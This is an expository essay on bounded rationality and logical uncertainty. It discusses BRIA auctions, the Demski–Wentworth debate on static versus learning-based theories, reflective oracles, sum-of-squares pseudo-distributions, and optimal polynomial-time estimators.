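A BRIA aims only at the reward in the current round. If a blue box gives a high reward now but lowers rewards for the next 1,000 rounds, a BRIA should still take it. Testing an option can also do permanent damage, because the theory allows later problems to depend on earlier choices. One bad option could lead to a future in which every option gives a reward of 0, and an agent that takes it can still meet both BRIA conditions.

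Oesterheld suggests to Filan that the auction could give each winner a share of later rewards, with more distant rewards counting for less. He has not analysed this in detail and expects complications. For example, a hypothesis with a good plan for 100 rounds might be outbid halfway through by a foolish hypothesis, so it must promise less than the plan is worth.

The auction also fails to produce the policies that a thin prior is meant to support. Suppose Omega repeats its offer many times. The auction pays a hypothesis only for the current round, and paying Omega lowers the reward in any round when it asks for money. A hypothesis that recommends refusing can therefore accurately promise a higher reward than one that recommends paying, and outbid it. The auction would presumably learn to refuse almost every time. Garrabrant finds the same failure in a similar problem for an agent that explores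 and uses a logical inductor to choose.

### The cost of testing

A logical inductor can test a new trader by giving it a little money, which barely affects the prices, and seeing whether its bets succeed. Advice about what to do is harder to test, because you have to follow it. As Oesterheld puts it to Filan, if someone tells you to exercise more and you ignore them, you never find out whether they were right. A BRIA sometimes has to follow a hypothesis that has done terribly so far, because the hypothesis may only have been unlucky.

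The allowance in the auction determines how often this happens. Suppose the first hypothesis on the list reliably earns 0.5, and the tenth could earn 0.6 but has never won a round. The tenth needs a balance above 0.5 to win. This takes more than 10^21 rounds with an allowance of 1/(t × i²), but only about 660 with an allowance of 1/(√t × i²), which also meets the requirements. However, the larger allowance also goes to hypotheses that promise far more than they earn. Over a million rounds, it permits a total overestimation of about 3,300, compared with about 24 for the smaller one. The theory doesn't settle this trade-off, because it requires only that average overestimation disappears and that every hypothesis eventually gets enough money.

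The tests also never stop. If a BRIA has to name a price for a bet on a coin toss in each round, it will name 1/2 in almost every round, but Oesterheld says it will also name every other available price infinitely often. A logical inductor's prices converge, so the guarantee for BRIAs is weaker in this respect.

### Early and rare decisions

Neither condition restricts what an agent does in any finite number of rounds. An agent could prefer the digit to a guaranteed 0.6 for the first trillion rounds and still be a BRIA, because a trillion rounds make no difference to a long-run average.

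The theory may also fail to constrain decisions that keep recurring but become rare enough. Suppose the bet on a digit comes up only in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. An agent could estimate a reward of 1 in each of these rounds and always take the bet over the guaranteed 0.6. No hypothesis can promise more than 1, so the agent never rejects one in these rounds. It overestimates the reward, but there are only 20 such rounds in the first million, and their share keeps shrinking. If the agent meets both conditions in the remaining rounds, it is a BRIA, even though it makes the worse choice every time this bet comes up.

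Oesterheld and colleagues accept that their theory gives no advice on individual decisions. A theory that did everything one might hope for would tell us how best to use ten hours on a particular computer to solve any given problem, and what odds to offer a colleague on Goldbach's conjecture. They claim that "such a theory cannot exist", but they do not prove it. The closest they come to supporting the claim is their objection to bounded optimality, which is that designing the best program for a given machine is hard in general, and the designer may face the same paradoxes of self-reference as the agent.

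The Simplified Adversarial Offer supports part of the claim. For any program that runs for ten hours, we can set up an offer in which a₁ pays 1 if that program chooses a₀ and 0 if it chooses a₁. That program can get at most 1/2, and another program with the opposite choice built in does better, so no program is best on every problem. But this does not show that a theory could never recommend reasonable odds on Goldbach's conjecture, since odds can be reasonable without coming from a program that is best on every problem.

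## The dispute over whether a static theory is needed

If no theory can tell an agent what odds to offer on Goldbach's conjecture today, it may be a mistake to want one. Abram Demski defended a version of this view in 2019 in the comments on John Wentworth's post *Embedded Agency via Abstraction*. Wentworth replied that a theory of single decisions has to come first.

### Demski and Wentworth on one-shot agents

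The post takes up a problem that Demski and Garrabrant had described, which is that an agent's model of the world has to fit inside that world. Wentworth compares such a model to a street map, which leaves out almost everything about the streets but still answers some questions reliably. In the comments, he says the simplest agent he can imagine is a finite piece of a huge circuit that takes in information, calculates for a while and outputs one decision aimed at a goal.

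Demski objects that this picture leaves out how the agent learned to choose. He argues roughly as follows:

1. We can't expect an agent without logical omniscience to get any single decision right, on almost any understanding of "right".
2. We can't even expect it to respond in the best way to its own uncertainty. Its beliefs may be in order, but it may not yet have learned how to act in this kind of situation.
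3. We can expect it to improve over time, as long as nothing kills it first. A theory of bounded rationality should therefore judge how the agent changes.

His model for such a theory is logical induction, whose prices violate the probability axioms on any given day but gradually come to satisfy them.

Step 1 supports less than it seems to. A static theory of the bet on the 10^100th digit of π would only have to explain why taking the guaranteed 0.6 is reasonable for an agent that can't find the digit. It could do this without determining the digit, much as the standard theory can justify taking an umbrella without determining whether it will rain. Step 2 is harder to answer, because a limited agent can misapply any rule we give it, but a standard can still be useful when people fall short of it.

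Wentworth agrees that we eventually need a theory of agents that improve, but he thinks one-shot agents are far easier to understand, and he doesn't expect much progress on the rest until we understand one-shot agents. For example, people recognised that cats pursue goals, and worked out some of what cats want and can learn, long before anyone knew about evolution. A cat also has a short life and learns only a little, so a theory about the long run describes it badly. Wentworth adds that we need an account of one-shot agents just to specify what a learning process is supposed to produce.

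Demski thinks the example overstates the case. Cats don't get everything right the first time, and he suspects that the gap between cats and the deep-learning systems of 2019 had more to do with learning than with static choice. He also points out that theorists have already studied static choice at length, so the easy discoveries are more likely to be elsewhere. The example also seems weak because Wentworth mainly wants to recognise and describe agents, and one can do that for a cat without knowing whether it should have chosen differently.

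Demski also concedes that static questions are often easier to analyse, and that a theory of learning still lets us look at the agent at a single moment. He accepts that requiring an agent to learn would exclude one that acts intelligently once, in isolation, though he wonders whether such an agent could be anything but a "Boltzmann brain", a mind assembled by chance movements of particles. He admits that a theory about limits avoids finite problems, and has sometimes called it the easy version of the subject and one-shot rationality the hard one.

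Demski and Wentworth have different agents in mind, which is why this last remark seems to reverse Wentworth's ranking. One-shot choice is relatively easy to analyse if the agent is logically omniscient and has unlimited computing power. Demski considers it hard for a bounded agent, and he notes that nobody has found anything like a thin prior, which would combine eventual coherence with ordinary Bayesian reasoning at each moment. His case for the dynamic approach therefore seems to depend largely on the lack of a good static theory. He tells Wentworth to continue with the static approach if it is making progress.

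### What long-run guarantees leave out

The most obvious objection to purely dynamic accounts is that they guarantee nothing at any finite time. A logical inductor can have any prices on a given day, and a boundedly rational inductive agent can choose badly for a trillion rounds.

A second complaint concerns decisions the agent can't repeat or undo. Someone deciding whether to have a risky operation can't try both options many times and compare the averages. Oesterheld and colleagues' agents learn by testing options, and a test can do permanent damage. Demski's own argument assumes that nothing kills the agent while it learns, and he tells Wentworth that he would like guarantees against catastrophic mistakes.

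A third is that these accounts don't specify how much computation is enough. An engineer with a year of computing time would want to know whether a logical inductor's beliefs about a given sentence will be good by the end of that year. No program can answer this for every sentence, because there is no computable bound on how long the inductor's beliefs about individual sentences take to converge.

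Mercier and colleagues object that limit-computable probabilities are useless to a reasoner who has to stop at a finite time. This objection applies fully to the limits of a logical inductor's prices. It doesn't apply in the same way to the daily prices, because a program computes those, so a reasoner who stops on day 10 has a complete set. The daily prices also have more in their favour than early approximations to Demski's 2012 prior, because a logical inductor eventually learns patterns among theorems before the proofs arrive. But a weaker form of the objection remains, because the reasoner can't tell whether the inductor has learned those patterns by day 10 and so doesn't know whether to trust its prices.

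One reply is that computer scientists often use asymptotic standards. "Polynomial time" also ignores any finite number of cases, and it has still been a useful guide to which methods work in practice. But that success depends partly on people running the methods and seeing how well they perform, and the known algorithm for logical induction is far too slow to test this way.

Another reply is that few decisions are unique. An agent that faces one bet on a remote binary digit of π can first practise on thousands of digits it can compute. If about half of them are 1 and it finds no way to predict them, it has some reason to assign probability 1/2 to the remote digit being 1. This seems right for the digit, but it helps less with a decision unlike any the agent has met, and the agent still has to decide which earlier questions count as similar.

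Ordinary Bayesian theory has the same weakness in its priors, since it allows one that gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.9 for no reason. Demski describes Bayesian learning as a process in which better hypotheses come to dominate, much as fitter types spread in evolution. But once an agent has a prior and some evidence, the standard theory determines what it should believe and do next, whereas the logical induction criterion doesn't determine tomorrow's prices even when we know today's.

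### Reflective oracles

During the exchange, Demski says he may once have described reflective oracles as essentially solving the static problem, and he withdraws this as an overstatement. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the device. Giving a definite answer to such a question can make the answer false, as when an omniscient program faces the Simplified Adversarial Offer. Demski says reflective oracles handle this by using probability.

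Probability helps if the program in that offer can randomise. Suppose it takes a₀, which pays 1/2, with probability q. The other option, a₁, pays 1 if a separate run of the same program takes a₀, so it is worth q on average. At q = 1/2 both options are worth 1/2, so the program can know its own probabilities and have no reason to change them. This is a Nash equilibrium. Wentworth gives a similar example, in which a traffic map sends every driver down the emptiest road, which then fills up and makes the map wrong. The map does better if it randomly divides the drivers between several roads.

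This gives a static account of choice, since it describes what the agent does at one moment without any learning, but it still assumes logical omniscience. Demski describes it as an idealised picture with unlimited processing power, in which the agent could easily find the 10^100th digit of π. He calls reflective oracles "basically unrealistic", and Wentworth excludes oracles from his own theory because he wants it to be computable.

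Demski also doubts that the probabilities here mean the same thing as ordinary uncertainty. An agent with credence 1/2 in the remote digit would change that credence after a long enough calculation, but no calculation would move the program from q = 1/2. Wentworth is more confident that one interpretation of probability will cover both cases.

Finally, Demski objects that an equilibrium doesn't explain how an agent reaches it. If the program starts at q = 0.9, a₁ looks better. If it then switches entirely to a₁, a₀ looks better, so it can go back and forth forever. He thinks we need a theory of how the agent finds the equilibrium, which is again a theory of learning.

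### Pseudo-distributions

Computer scientists have developed a static theory that does not assume logical omniscience. It requires an agent's expectations to pass every consistency test up to a certain complexity, but not the more complex ones. The theory comes from the sum-of-squares method, a general way of solving systems of polynomial equations. *Sum-of-Squares Proofs and the Quest toward Optimal Algorithms* (Barak and Steurer, 2014) surveys the method.

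To apply it to beliefs, represent each claim by a variable that is +1 if the claim is true and −1 if it is false. A probability distribution gives every polynomial in these variables an average value. A pseudo-expectation Ẽ of degree ℓ also gives a value to every polynomial of degree at most ℓ, but there need not be a distribution behind it. (The degree is the largest number of variables multiplied together in one term, so xy has degree 2.) It has to meet three conditions:

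1. Ẽ(1) = 1.
2. Ẽ(aP + bQ) = aẼ(P) + bẼ(Q), for any numbers a and b.
3. Ẽ(P²) ≥ 0 for every polynomial P of degree at most ℓ/2.

Condition 3 holds for real averages because a square is never negative. Ẽ must also respect any equation that the variables obey, such as x² = 1, when both sides are multiplied by another polynomial, as long as the product has degree at most ℓ. The imagined distribution behind Ẽ is called a pseudo-distribution.

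Suppose an agent is thinking about three remote binary digits of π, with x, y and z equal to +1 for a 1 and −1 for a 0. It considers each digit equally likely to be 0 or 1, and it thinks any two differ with probability 3/4. So Ẽ(x) = 0 and Ẽ(xy) = 1/4 − 3/4 = −1/2, and likewise for the other digits and pairs. These beliefs are consistent for any one pair. But among three binary digits at most two pairs can differ, so the three probabilities can add up to at most 2, and here they add up to 2.25. A bookmaker could sell the agent a ticket on each pair for 75 dollars that pays 100 dollars if the two digits differ, and would collect 225 dollars and never pay out more than 200.

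The agent nevertheless passes every test of degree 2. For any numbers a, b, c and d,

Ẽ((a + bx + cy + dz)²) = a² + ½[(b − c)² + (b − d)² + (c − d)²],

which is never negative. At degree 4 it fails. Let s = xy + yz + xz. Because x², y² and z² all equal 1, (1 + s)² works out as 4 + 4s. The agent has Ẽ(s) = −3/2, so it gives this square a value of 4 − 6 = −2. If we vary the probability that each pair differs, the tests of degree 2 allow anything up to 3/4, while those of degree 4 allow only up to 2/3, which is the correct limit.

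For n claims, a program can find a degree-ℓ pseudo-distribution in about n^ℓ time, up to a constant factor in the exponent. With 100 claims and degree 4, there are about 4 million values to set, compared with about 10^30 combinations of truth values. At degree 2n, the method detects every inconsistency in a system of equations but is then as slow as checking all the combinations.

Barak and Steurer also present a theorem that shows which errors the theory allows. For any system of equations whose solutions are suitably bounded, either there is a proof of degree ℓ that the equations have no solution, or there is a pseudo-distribution of degree ℓ that satisfies them, but not both. Such a proof derives −1 = S + (multiples of the equations), where S is a sum of squares. This is impossible if the equations hold, because S can't be negative. The theory therefore counts an agent's inconsistent beliefs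 as a fault only if there is a proof of limited degree that they are inconsistent.

Long proofs can still have a low degree. In the chain p1, p1→p2, p2→p3 and so on, an agent that is certain of all the premises and passes the tests of degree 2 has to be certain of p1000, since certainty passes along one link at a time. As in depth-bounded logic, the agent has to accept a conclusion that takes many steps to reach if each step is easy.

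Pseudo-expectations are additive, unlike the belief functions of depth-bounded logic, so every bet whose payoff is a polynomial of degree at most ℓ has a single expected value, and the agent can choose by expected utility. It may still choose badly. At degree 2, the agent in the example values the three tickets at 225 dollars. Juba (2018), in *Polynomial-time probabilistic reasoning with partial observations via implicit learning in probability logics*, treats the same restricted proofs as a probability logic for agents that learn from partial observations and have no explicit model of the distribution.

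### Beliefs about a hidden clique

Passing these tests doesn't determine a credence. Suppose we express the calculation of the 10^100th digit as a system of equations, and no proof of degree ℓ rules out either value. Barak and Steurer's theorem then gives one pseudo-distribution in which the digit is certainly 1 and another in which it is certainly 0. Any weighted average of the two also passes the tests, so the agent may have any credence from 0 to 1.

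Barak, Hopkins and colleagues (2016), in *A Nearly Tight Sum-of-Squares Lower Bound for the Planted Clique Problem*, add a condition that does select a credence, for one kind of problem. Someone builds a graph by tossing a coin to decide whether to connect each pair of points, then picks k points at random and connects them all to each other to form a "clique". Somebody else, who sees only the finished graph, has to find the clique. In a graph with a million points, the largest clique that arises by chance is unlikely to exceed about 40 points, so a hidden clique of 100 is almost certainly the only one of its size. But the best fast methods known find hidden cliques only when k is at least roughly the square root of the number of points, here 1,000.

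The graph determines whether point 17 is in the clique, but an observer with limited time can reasonably be unsure. Before looking at the graph, the observer should have a credence of 1 in 10,000, because 100 of the 1,000,000 points are in the clique. Points in the clique have about 50 more connections than other points, on average. If point 17 has 501,000 connections, rather than the usual 500,000 or so, Bayes' rule raises the credence to about 1.2 in 10,000. Barak (2016), in *Bayesianism, frequentism, and the planted clique, or do algorithms believe in unicorns?*, uses an update of this kind as an illustration, and notes that doing the same for triangles and larger patterns soon becomes very complicated.

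Barak and colleagues therefore don't work out each update separately. They require the estimates to be calibrated for every simple quantity f, meaning one that is a polynomial of low degree in both the graph and the clique:

average of Ẽ(f) over purely random graphs = average of f over graphs with a hidden clique.

The left side uses graphs without a hidden clique because the observer can't tell them from graphs with one. This condition essentially determines the pseudo-distribution, and the estimates then respond to evidence such as the number of connections. Barak and colleagues prove that, for k somewhat below the square root of the number of points, the resulting beliefs almost always pass all the tests of a given low degree. The observer thus has consistent beliefs about a clique that doesn't exist, which Barak compares to estimating the probability that a unicorn has blue eyes.

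Pseudo-distributions are a fully static account, because a program can check at a given moment whether an agent meets the conditions. They cover finite systems of polynomial equations, including problems in propositional logic, but not claims about all numbers, such as Goldbach's conjecture. The calibration condition also requires a known random process that produces the problems. No such process produced the digits of π, so an agent would have to choose a class of problems to calibrate against, and the theory doesn't specify which one. Barak expects that a fuller theory of probabilities for bounded observers, going far beyond sums of squares, has yet to be discovered.

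### Optimal polynomial-time estimators

Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, starts from a class of problems and asks for the best guesses an efficient program can make about them. In Kosoy's example, a car passes with licence plate number 7614829, and a friend bets you at 10 to 1 that the number is composite. You can't test in your head whether it is prime, but you know that about 1 in ln N numbers near N are prime, which is about 6.3% here. The number is odd, which doubles the chance, and it isn't divisible by 3 or 5, which multiplies the chance by a further 3/2 and 5/4, giving about 24% (Kosoy rounds along the way and gets 22%). You need only a 1 in 11 chance to break even, so you should take the bet, even though you would lose it because the number is 271 × 28099.

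For the general definition, fix a yes-or-no question about strings of symbols and, for each size k, a probability distribution over the strings one might be asked about. Let f(x) be 1 if the answer for x is yes and 0 if it is no. A program P whose running time is polynomial in k is an optimal estimator if, for every other such program Q,

average of (P(x) − f(x))² ≤ average of (Q(x) − f(x))² + ε(k),

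where the averages are over the strings of size k and ε(k) shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial. Kosoy also considers versions with other limits on the error and on the programs.

Optimal estimators behave much like probabilities. Under suitable conditions, about 30% of the questions to which an optimal estimator gives roughly 0.3 have the answer yes. The estimates for two incompatible claims add up to the estimate that one or the other is true, and conditional estimates obey the usual formula for conditional probability. If one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, then answering 1/2 every time is optimal for some problems. Any two optimal estimators for the same problem agree closely on average, so the choice of credences is much less arbitrary than in most theories of logical uncertainty.

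Kosoy even obtains conditional estimates for false suppositions, provided it is hard enough to find out that they are false. This is something like what a thin prior needs. It wouldn't be enough for an agent that has already computed the digit in Omega's offer, because the false supposition is then easy to reject.

An optimal estimator doesn't always exist, but Kosoy proves that every problem has one, by a particular standard of small error, if the program may consult a short string of advice for each size. The proof puts the best short program into the advice, and there may be no way to compute which program that is. A more useful theorem covers problems for which one can efficiently generate examples along with roughly correct answers. For example, it is hard to tell whether a large number's smallest prime factor ends in 7, but anyone who made the number by multiplying two primes knows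 the answer. The estimator generates many such examples, tries all programs up to a certain length on them, and uses the one with the smallest squared error.

Whether an optimal estimator exists for remote digits of π depends on how we group the questions. Suppose the only question at each size k is whether the 2^k-th binary digit is 1. Kosoy's argument against optimal estimators in such cases uses two programs, one that always answers 1 and one that always answers 0. At each size, one of them is exactly right. An optimal estimator has to do almost as well as both at every size, so it has to be almost perfect. If no efficient program can compute these digits, no optimal estimator exists, so always answering 1/2 isn't optimal. Now suppose the question at size k is about a digit chosen at random between positions 2^k and 2^(k+1). If no efficient program can predict such digits noticeably better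 than chance, then answering 1/2 is optimal. The agents in Oesterheld and colleagues' theory can learn to value even the first sequence at 1/2, because the theory averages over rounds.

The definition applies to any class of yes-or-no questions, although Kosoy motivates it with questions that can be settled in a predictable time, such as whether 7614829 is prime. A bet on whether there are any odd perfect numbers might never be settled, and Kosoy thinks it is much less clear that such claims have meaningful probabilities. The definition also allows any polynomial running time. Primality can be tested in polynomial time, so an optimal estimator for it is almost always right. The 24% probability in the licence plate example therefore assumes a much tighter limit than the theory imposes.

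An optimal estimator gives a single number for each question, but it is only required to be optimal asymptotically. The definition allows any errors at finitely many input sizes, so an estimator can assign 7614829 a 90% chance of being prime and still be optimal.
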